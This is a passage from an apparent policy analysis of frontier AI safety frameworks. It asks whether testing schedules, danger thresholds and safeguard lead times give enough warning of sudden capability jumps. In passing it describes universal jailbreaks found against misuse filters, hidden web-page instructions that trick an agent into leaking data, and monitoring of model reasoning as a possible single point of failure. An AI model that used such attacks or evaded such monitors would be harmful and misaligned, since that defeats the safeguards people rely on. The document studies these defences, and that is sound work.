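The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. As in the dispute over emergence, the all-or-nothing score showed no improvement, while the step-by-step record suggested a modest one. If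 later models help a little more at each step, the completion rate could rise quickly.

Expert forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. A company that treated high benchmark scores as proof of danger would have made a similar mistake and raised the kind of false alarm that weakens support for acting early.

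The trial was also slow. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication, longer than the 7.2-month buffer in the earlier example. A company running its own trial could act before publishing, but the laboratory work alone took two months. By publication, the companies had released several newer models, and a null result for the old models could not rule out danger from the newer ones.

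### Would the biology tests catch a step change?

Anthropic's more recent biology tests measure how much a model can help experts rather than novices. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams worked on several scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

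But no report by a team using this or any earlier model had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. The estimate of working days saved had nearly doubled, yet nobody outside the company could tell how many days would count as dangerous. The feasibility score is closer to what matters, but it could stay low while the model lacks good judgement and then rise abruptly once the model gains it. Mowshowitz expected someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and was "not convinced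 that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Mowshowitz thought there was only a small chance that an improvement as modest as Mythos 5.2 had crossed the line.

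## How often do the frameworks test, and where do they set thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each initially set a numerical limit on how far a model could advance before the next round of dangerous-capability tests, but all three later dropped it. Their newer rules call for tests or reports at certain events, such as a release, or leave the timing to the company. The definitions of the danger thresholds have become longer and in places more precise, but none of the three companies now gives a figure for the safety buffer below the thresholds.

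### The first schedules

OpenAI set the tightest rule in its December 2023 framework, promising tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic promised tests at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in 3.6 months, quadruples in 7.2 months and grows sixfold in 9.3 months.

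A schedule based on effective compute requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, without any change to the policy. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, OpenAI's rule would have required tests every 1.8 months. A calendar limit doesn't adjust this way, but it covers improvements that need little extra training, which a compute rule can miss. Such improvements have become more important. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, so the company was releasing better models more often.

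In a review of its framework's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

More seriously, the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy called for. Anthropic said its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed minimal risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that abrupt jumps would break. It added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed possible sudden changes in relevant abilities with scale as a limitation of its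 analysis of misaligned models.

### Why the companies wanted flexibility

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month limit to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. A rushed test that misses a dangerous ability gives no warning, but at tenfold growth a year, the extra three months require a buffer about 1.8 times as large. Anthropic removed its figure for the buffer in the same revision.

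Anthropic also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each danger threshold. Fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The change rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to treat a model as close to a threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. It also leaves outsiders without a specific score to look for.

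OpenAI's reason was the pace of its releases. It wanted automated tests it could repeat for every new model, and occasional slower, deeper studies to check that those tests still measured the right thing. Automated tests shorten both the evaluation interval and the decision time in the time budget. The weak point is the gap between the deeper studies, for which the 2025 framework sets no fixed length.

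| | First rule | Later rules | Stated safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months | 2024: every fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements after training. 2026: a risk report every three to six months, plus extra analyses of some stronger models | Sixfold in 2023, no figure since October 2024 |
| OpenAI | 2023: every twofold rise, or a major breakthrough | 2025: before deployment and during development | No figure |
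| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning | 2025: "regularly" for the most powerful models, and for any that might show an exceptional gain | At least the testing interval in 2024, no figure since 2025 |

OpenAI may change its framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber security to a new model.

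Google DeepMind's rule about exceptional gains calls for a test only after someone suspects that a model's abilities have jumped, yet testing is the usual way to find out. A general benchmark might raise the suspicion, but the previous sections described abilities that rose sharply while broad measures stayed near their trend. The rule is a useful addition to a fixed testing schedule but a weak replacement for one.

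### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

Since February 2026, Anthropic's only recurring deadline has been for publishing a risk report, not for testing. Anthropic also tests models when it releases them and describes the results in a "system card", a long document that accompanies each major model. The risk reports are meant to be more thorough and to cover all its public models together, plus some it uses only internally.

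Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If a dangerous ability appears the day after one coverage date, and the next report comes out six months after the last, the public might wait seven months to read about it.

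Two rules are supposed to prevent such a long silence. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so a company that is slow to recognise a jump can publish late without breaking the 30-day rule.

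An if-then commitment depends first on when the developer learns that a model has gained a capability, which may be months before it publishes the finding. If Anthropic tests its internal models every week, its evaluation interval is a week, whatever the reporting schedule. But the policy doesn't promise weekly tests, so anyone relying on its text has to assume a longer interval.

### The intervals in the time budget

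The earlier example allowed one month to test and decide and six months to put safeguards in place. During those seven months, effective compute grows 3.8-fold at the tenfold annual rate. If a company tests at every k-fold rise, a model can also grow k-fold before anyone looks at it, so the buffer needed is

**Buffer = k × 3.8**

Under OpenAI's original twofold rule, the buffer has to be about 7.7-fold. If progress doubles in speed, growth over the seven months rises to 14.7-fold and the buffer has to be 29-fold. Growth between tests stays twofold because the tests come sooner, whereas under a calendar rule it would increase as well.

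| Rule | Longest interval at tenfold growth a year | Buffer needed | Buffer needed at hundredfold growth | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2023: fourfold or three months | 3 months | 6.8-fold | 46-fold | Sixfold |
| OpenAI 2023: twofold | 3.6 months | 7.7-fold | 29-fold | None |
| Anthropic 2024: fourfold or six months | 6 months | 12-fold | 59-fold | None |
| Google DeepMind 2024: sixfold | 9.3 months | 23-fold | 88-fold | At least sixfold |
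| Anthropic 2026: six months between reports | 6 months | 12-fold | 147-fold | None |

Anthropic's first policy comes closest to giving enough warning, mainly because of its three-month limit. Its sixfold buffer lasts 9.3 months at tenfold annual growth, about three weeks short of the ten months needed. Google DeepMind also had a three-month rule, but only for fine-tuning. If that rule had applied to every new model, the company would have needed the same buffers as Anthropic.

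A company needs a smaller buffer if it stops developing more capable models as soon as it confirms the alert. Anthropic's 2023 rules would then have needed a 2.2-fold buffer at the slower speed and a 4.6-fold buffer at the faster one, so their sixfold buffer was enough in both cases. Google DeepMind's sixfold rule would have needed a 7.3-fold buffer even at the slower speed, which is more than its stated minimum.

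The last row of the table is a worst case because it ignores the tests that accompany each release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April. Full tests at that two-month interval would reduce the buffer needed to about 5.6-fold at tenfold growth, less than under any of the old rules. Testing at release can therefore be frequent when a company releases models often, but it works badly if the company uses a much stronger model internally for a long time before release. A model that the company never releases may not get such a test at all.

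The table omits OpenAI's 2025 rule and Google DeepMind's later one because neither gives a testing interval to calculate with. For OpenAI, how much this matters depends on the capability level. A model that reaches the "High" level in biology needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, so a test shortly before release may be early enough if OpenAI is willing to delay the release. But OpenAI also requires suitable security at that level during development. At the "Critical" level, it requires all the safeguards during development, so a test at the end of development comes too late.

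### What counts as dangerous

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a catastrophic weapon; separately, replaces the rare experts that a well-funded team would need for a novel one | High: helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat without human help | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
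| Cyber security | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems, or devises new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any Google team working on improving AI, at similar cost |
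| Separate alert threshold | None | The High level partly serves as one for Critical | Yes |
| Distance to danger threshold | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The companies largely agree on the lower biology threshold, which concerns roughly the person in Karnofsky's example. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for novel weapons. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) referred to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic lowered the bar to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also made the required ability more specific. The model must be able to do the work for which a team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

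OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic similarly compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines keep the threshold from rising as AI becomes common. Without one, a company making a series of small improvements could argue each time that its new model added little to what people could already get from last year's models.

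Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is the largest gap in the table, because some of the most abrupt recent gains, such as the one on Zero Energy, have been in hacking. Anthropic can still restrict a model's use for cyberattacks, but its policy sets no level of hacking ability at which it must do so. OpenAI has two such levels. Its *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, all without a person guiding each step.

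These definitions don't specify test scores, so a company has to decide which tests to use and how well a model must do on them to count as "significantly" helping a novice. It also has to decide what makes a target "reasonably" well defended. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The 60-point and 80-point thresholds in the earlier example are therefore much more precise than any in the current frameworks.

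### How much faster is "dramatic acceleration"?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most numerical of the current definitions, and the company has changed it repeatedly. It introduced the threshold in October 2024, partly because automated research could speed up AI too much for the company to test for new risks in time. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and another for dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 of its framework replaced both with a single threshold, which a model meets if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

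Readers could take that to mean doubling either overall progress or the researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. Under Cotra's model, discussed earlier, doubling progress takes far more than doubling productivity, so an alert based on productivity would have come much sooner.

The July version gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

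- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
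- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Comparing with the fastest earlier rate can raise the threshold. For example, if progress without AI's help had already been 50% faster in 2025 than in 2018–2024, AI would now have to bring the pace to three times the 2018–2024 rate. Under version 3.0, twice that rate would have been enough.

Anthropic added the requirement about the trend to settle another case, in which growth in computing power slows while help from AI increases, so the overall rate of progress stays the same. Progress might then be much faster than without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process.

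The acceleration threshold reasonably defines one particular danger, but it doesn't measure how much warning remains. A safety buffer shrinks whenever progress speeds up, whatever the cause. If Anthropic doubled its pace by buying more chips, every buffer would last half as long, but the threshold would not be met. The company would need a separate rule that shortens the evaluation interval when overall progress speeds up. The compute-based schedules of 2023 did this automatically.

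OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger change. One of its two criteria is that a generation of improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months. At that pace, a fourfold buffer that used to last 7.2 months would last about six weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's models would make as much progress as they used to make in fifteen months before the company had confirmed the acceleration.

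OpenAI labels this criterion a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. It also says that OpenAI should have made significant progress on the security and safety research needed at Critical by the time a model reaches High. That makes High a real alert threshold, because OpenAI has something to do when a model reaches it. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long it would take to get from High to Critical.

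Anthropic has no equivalent earlier stage, although its policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are lower or easier to measure. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the existing threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. So a company can cross the threshold with time still left before the worst outcomes, but the policy gives no estimate of that time either.

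The word "expects" may help more than any of the numbers, because benchmarks measure models that researchers built months earlier, and a company that waits for them to show a doubling will learn about it late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic relied on expectations about future models when it declared the threshold met in November. The week before, the company had warned investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

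### What else version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 3.0 rewrite, still contained the original promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated this into what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Critics disagree about whether this change weakened the policy, and a later section covers that dispute.

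The change makes the timing of safeguards depend more on Anthropic's published safety roadmap. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and protection against misuse, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. The company intends to grade its own progress and to avoid weakening a goal just because it missed it. With a roadmap, Anthropic can start work well before an alert, which reduces the response time. But the goals aren't automatically tied to the next model's abilities, so the company could meet every date on the roadmap and still have safeguards ready too late if those abilities jump.

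Anthropic also stopped specifying exact controls for future capability levels, which it had found too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. At the lower biology threshold, for instance, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This avoids committing the company to a safeguard that may be obsolete by the time it is needed, but it makes preparation harder to measure because there is no clear way to tell how close an argument is to complete.

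The July revision was smaller. It redefined the acceleration threshold and introduced the 30-day gap between coverage date and publication, so staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. It required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted something, and it let different outside reviewers examine different parts of a report. It also narrowed access to the unredacted reports, from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

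### SaferAI's grading

In December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its framework, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks so far. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

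Under the criteria, which follow the logic of an if-then commitment, thresholds should include a safety margin. The frameworks scored low in the most relevant categories. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting the thresholds, and even a combination of the best practices reached only 39%. Continuous monitoring against the thresholds falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21%.

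Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already thought of. This is a particular problem for warning time because an alert threshold only works for an ability that someone is testing. If a jump brings an ability the company does not test for, it can run every scheduled test without detecting that ability.

The overall percentages are a poor measure of warning time because a company can gain points for steps that don't make tests happen sooner, such as appointing a risk officer or involving its auditors. Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored written commitments rather than practice, and the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They suggest low scores may be natural in such a young field, and conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools for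 the companies than as a way for others to hold them to account.

### Timing rules in law

Some of these commitments now have legal force. GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The laws contain several deadlines, but none of the laws sets a maximum interval between evaluations or a minimum safety buffer.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU act by signing the Code of Practice published in July 2025. The code requires a framework and lets the company choose when to run lighter tests during a model's life. The company can base the timing on dates, training computation or stage of development, for example, but must justify its choice. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the next level of risk. This requirement is closer to a rule about warning time than anything in the American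 laws. The company must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Large developers must review their frameworks once a year and publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Anthropic's first policy set the same interval for testing, but SB 53 requires only a summary of whatever assessments the company has made, not new tests.

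Other deadlines start only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. These reports may help other companies prepare, but they come too late to warn the company that had the incident.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The penalty may encourage developers to make vague commitments. A company that promises to test every three months breaks that promise if it takes three months and three days, as Anthropic once did, but it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to test "regularly". Anthropic's scaling policy leaves such legal requirements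 to separate compliance documents.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's current rules are the easiest of the three to check, at least for dates. Anyone can see whether a risk report has appeared within six months, and the reports dated February and August 2026 fit the schedule. Anthropic also publishes its old policies and a log of what it changed. But outsiders can't see when the 30-day limit starts, because it starts when Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier.

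Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes test results with a new model and whether it has assigned the model a High or Critical level. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives them no comparable way to check tests during development. Google DeepMind promises regular tests but gives too little detail for outsiders to check them at either stage. Its alert thresholds could be very informative if the company published them with the test scores.

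Even a precise threshold can be hard to verify. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. After reading METR's later public assessment, Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic's forecasts for future models might help settle such disagreements, but METR was not free to publish them.

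Outside review also takes time. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's review of the August report, which was part of a much larger investigation, appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July coverage date. At tenfold growth a year, a fourfold buffer lasts about twice that long. If growth were twice as fast, the buffer would have run out before the public could read that Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold.

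## How long do safeguards take to put in place?

The worked example allowed six months to put safeguards in place, but real response times range from hours to years. A company can cut off access to a model almost at once, while protecting the model's weights from a determined state may take longer than any warning would allow. The best evidence on cases between these two comes from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with the stronger protections they had promised for dangerous biological abilities.

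### Measures that take days

A developer can halt a training run, postpone a release or cut off some customers as soon as someone with the authority decides to. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which the next section covers, was one of these quick measures.

A company can also switch off individual features. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI disabled the model's memory and limited its network access, partly to prevent hidden instructions on web pages from tricking the model into leaking data.

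Banning users is quick too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which the company ran two days of traffic from its hired attackers through its enforcement system. The system flagged everyone who had been active, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts.

These measures are quick to put in place because they need little or no invention. They can hold off misuse by customers while the company builds better safeguards.

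### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic described its third AI Safety Level in its first policy, in September 2023, and activated it twenty months later, on 22 May 2025. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) gives that date for the announcement.

For most of that time, no model needed the protections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was still far enough below the threshold to go without them, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after this launch the company decided to protect its next leading model whether or not tests showed that the model needed it. Claude Opus 4 came out with the protections just under three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

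Anthropic put the safeguards in place less than three months after the decision, but only because much of the work already existed. The year before, it had run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Counted from the first description, the safeguards took twenty months, which probably overstates the time needed because there was little reason to hurry at first.

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of filters, which are language models trained to monitor conversations and block dangerous answers as they appear. To train them, Anthropic listed requests to block, acceptable requests that were close to the dangerous ones, and clearly harmless requests, then used the list to generate artificial examples. The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's protections, because someone building a weapon would need help many times over a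 long period and would get little use from a trick that worked once.

On the day of the launch, the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. One required a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief needs 200 days to copy it. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and did not yet expect them to make theft that hard. It also still had to remove exceptions and bypasses from its controls.

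The security standard did not cover employees with standing access to the weights or states that specifically target the company. The version of the policy that Anthropic used for these definitions took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The safeguards ready in May 2025 were a first version, aimed at a limited set of attackers.

Anthropic's report also gives a reason not to wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Determining this takes longer as models approach the threshold, so the decision takes more time just when the buffer is running out.

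### OpenAI's first High model in biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that upcoming models would probably reach the company's High level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting this of "some of the successors" of the o3 model, but gave no date. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High, 29 days after its announcement.

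The public had a month's notice, but OpenAI's safeguards built on more than a year of work in biology and chemistry. Early versions were already running on o3 and other models below the threshold, which let OpenAI improve its filters and the way staff reviewed suspicious conversations before the safeguards were required.

To misuse the model at launch, an attacker would have had to get past several layers of protection and avoid a ban. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training alone produced safe answers to 88% of the hardest prompts biology experts had devised. A fast filter checked all traffic for biology and passed what it found to a slower reasoning model, which looked for dangerous content. In tests, the filter caught 96% of the biology traffic, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in deliberately difficult examples.

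Outside testers still found gaps. AISI discovered seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of attacks and fixes. OpenAI patched all seven, but had not yet sent AISI the updated system for further testing when it published its results. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tested the safeguards, warned that they relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could be a single point of failure.

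Other parts were unfinished or unclear. OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted scientists fuller access. It described its security for the model weights in general terms. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High standard for security. The reviewer added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it.

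Like Anthropic, OpenAI added safeguards without proof that its model was dangerous. In one test, people without a biology background answered questions about making two biological agents, with and without the model. Average scores were 51% with it and 45% without it for one agent, and 37% and 38% for the other. The test was too small to detect anything but a big effect. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would still have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as one that other developers could copy.

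Both companies had time because the risk grew gradually. OpenAI described its earlier models as on the cusp of the High threshold and each recent gain as minor on its own. Anthropic had also seen its previous model improve. Claude Opus 4 was more of a surprise, since some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before, but by then the protections were nearly ready. Neither case shows what a company would do if a harmless model's successor were suddenly dangerous and nobody had started work on safeguards.

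### Security against states

Bans and filters don't work against someone who has stolen the model's weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) consulted security experts from government and industry and defined five levels of protection for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Commercial security products, login with more than a password |
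| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network except when in public use, eight independent layers |

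The security measures Anthropic activated in 2025 were roughly comparable to RAND's third security level, though they covered a narrower range of insider threats. RAND judged the fifth level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. It expected some of the work to take years but did not say how many.

Other sources give more specific timelines. An essay for the think tank IFP, by people who also worked on RAND's levels, proposes a government-led effort over two to three years, with tens of billions of dollars for full-scale data centres. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force that hoped to give American companies the option of level 5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. A forum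 post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that the research could take five years. Designs are becoming more concrete. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets one out for running models that are already trained, but it still has to be built.

At tenfold growth a year, a three-year response would need a thousandfold buffer, and a two-year buffer was already impractical. A company that wants this security in time therefore has to start without waiting for an alert. RAND similarly suggested that a company needing several security levels within a few years should start the slowest measures of the higher levels immediately, although it generally recommended finishing one level before investing in the next.

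Commitments to extreme security are also hard to write. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the problems that METR's policy team met when it advised companies. The first was the amount of staff time required. Some companies reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean taking the whole team off its research. For a small company, the commitment could therefore amount to a pause in research, while a large company can hire a security department and let its researchers continue.

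Painter also reported disagreement about whether a company can keep a determined state out or only delay it. Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. A company can't easily promise to reach a standard when experts disagree about what would meet it.

The "if" condition is also hard to assess. Companies mostly argue that their models are safe because the models can't yet do dangerous things, and Painter expected this argument to weaken as models passed harder tests. Automated AI research weakens it further, because a developer whose models improve themselves can't confidently say what they will be unable to do next. This was one reason for tying state-level security to automated research, but it means the most demanding safeguard is triggered by an ability that could shorten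 every other warning.

METR's original proposal also had an escape clause for companies facing dangerous rivals. Painter thought companies still had to spell out what they would owe the public and the authorities if they used it.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Few companies publish dates for their safety work, so Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) is unusually good evidence of planned lead times. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the outcomes of earlier goals.

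| Goal | Set | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customer data to detect misuse | February 2026 | 1 April | Finished 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose long-term security projects | February | 1 April | Finished by 2 April |
| Policy proposals for governments | February | 1 July | Met by 8 July |
| Automated attacks on its own filters that match human experts | February | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October, almost three months early |
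| Study of working under extreme security | April | 15 May, later 30 September | Finished at the later date, without the physical security part |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | April | 30 September | Finished on time |
| Checks on training data and on models' alignment | February | 1 October | Retired in October, partly met |
| Broad upgrade of company security | By May | 1 July 2027 | Open, with data centres added in October |

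Anthropic met most of its short deadlines or missed them by days. GovAI noted that the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, so it has a reason to choose dates it can meet.

Estimates for unfamiliar security work can be wrong in either direction. Anthropic planned to spend about six weeks on the first phase of the study of extreme security, but it took six months because the company moved people to the broad security upgrade. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had run real work in prototype environments and planned to put some of the systems that run its models in isolated environments soon.

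The automated attacks took seven and a half months to develop, but they then greatly shortened a later step. Anthropic compared them with its bug bounty on eight questions and three generations of filters. In all 24 combinations, they matched or beat the best human attempt, and they took 24 to 48 hours rather than weeks or months. AI can therefore shorten some response times as well as buffers. It will probably help most with work that a computer can do entirely, and less with constructing buildings or vetting employees.

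Nobody can reliably predict how long it will take to gather evidence that a model is aligned, meaning that it will not itself cause harm. Anthropic tested its arguments against deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It retired the goal behind this work while it considered which alignment goals would be more useful. Unlike installed security controls, which a team can count, evidence of alignment has no agreed test for when it is sufficient. The proposed waiting periods between models, covered in a later section, could leave more time to gather this evidence.

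The schedule for safeguards also has to match the forecast for capabilities. Anthropic thought its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. But it scheduled the broad security upgrade for July 2027. It declared its automated-research threshold met in November 2026, about eight months before the upgrade was due.

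### When outsiders have to respond

For hacking, much of the response depends on people outside the AI companies. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, someone has to fix them, and everyone who uses the software has to install the fixes.

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, the quick measure available to them. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell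 exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

Website owners had at most five days between the fixes and the first known successful exploits, and some systems go unpatched for years. RAND describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware were still using flaws from 2010–2012. RAND reported in 2024 that automated scans found known security problems on about 40% of websites.

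Defenders get some extra time if only a few companies have the dangerous model and restrict its use. That extra time ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index, it put the average lag at about three months. The best open models are still some months behind at the end of 2026.

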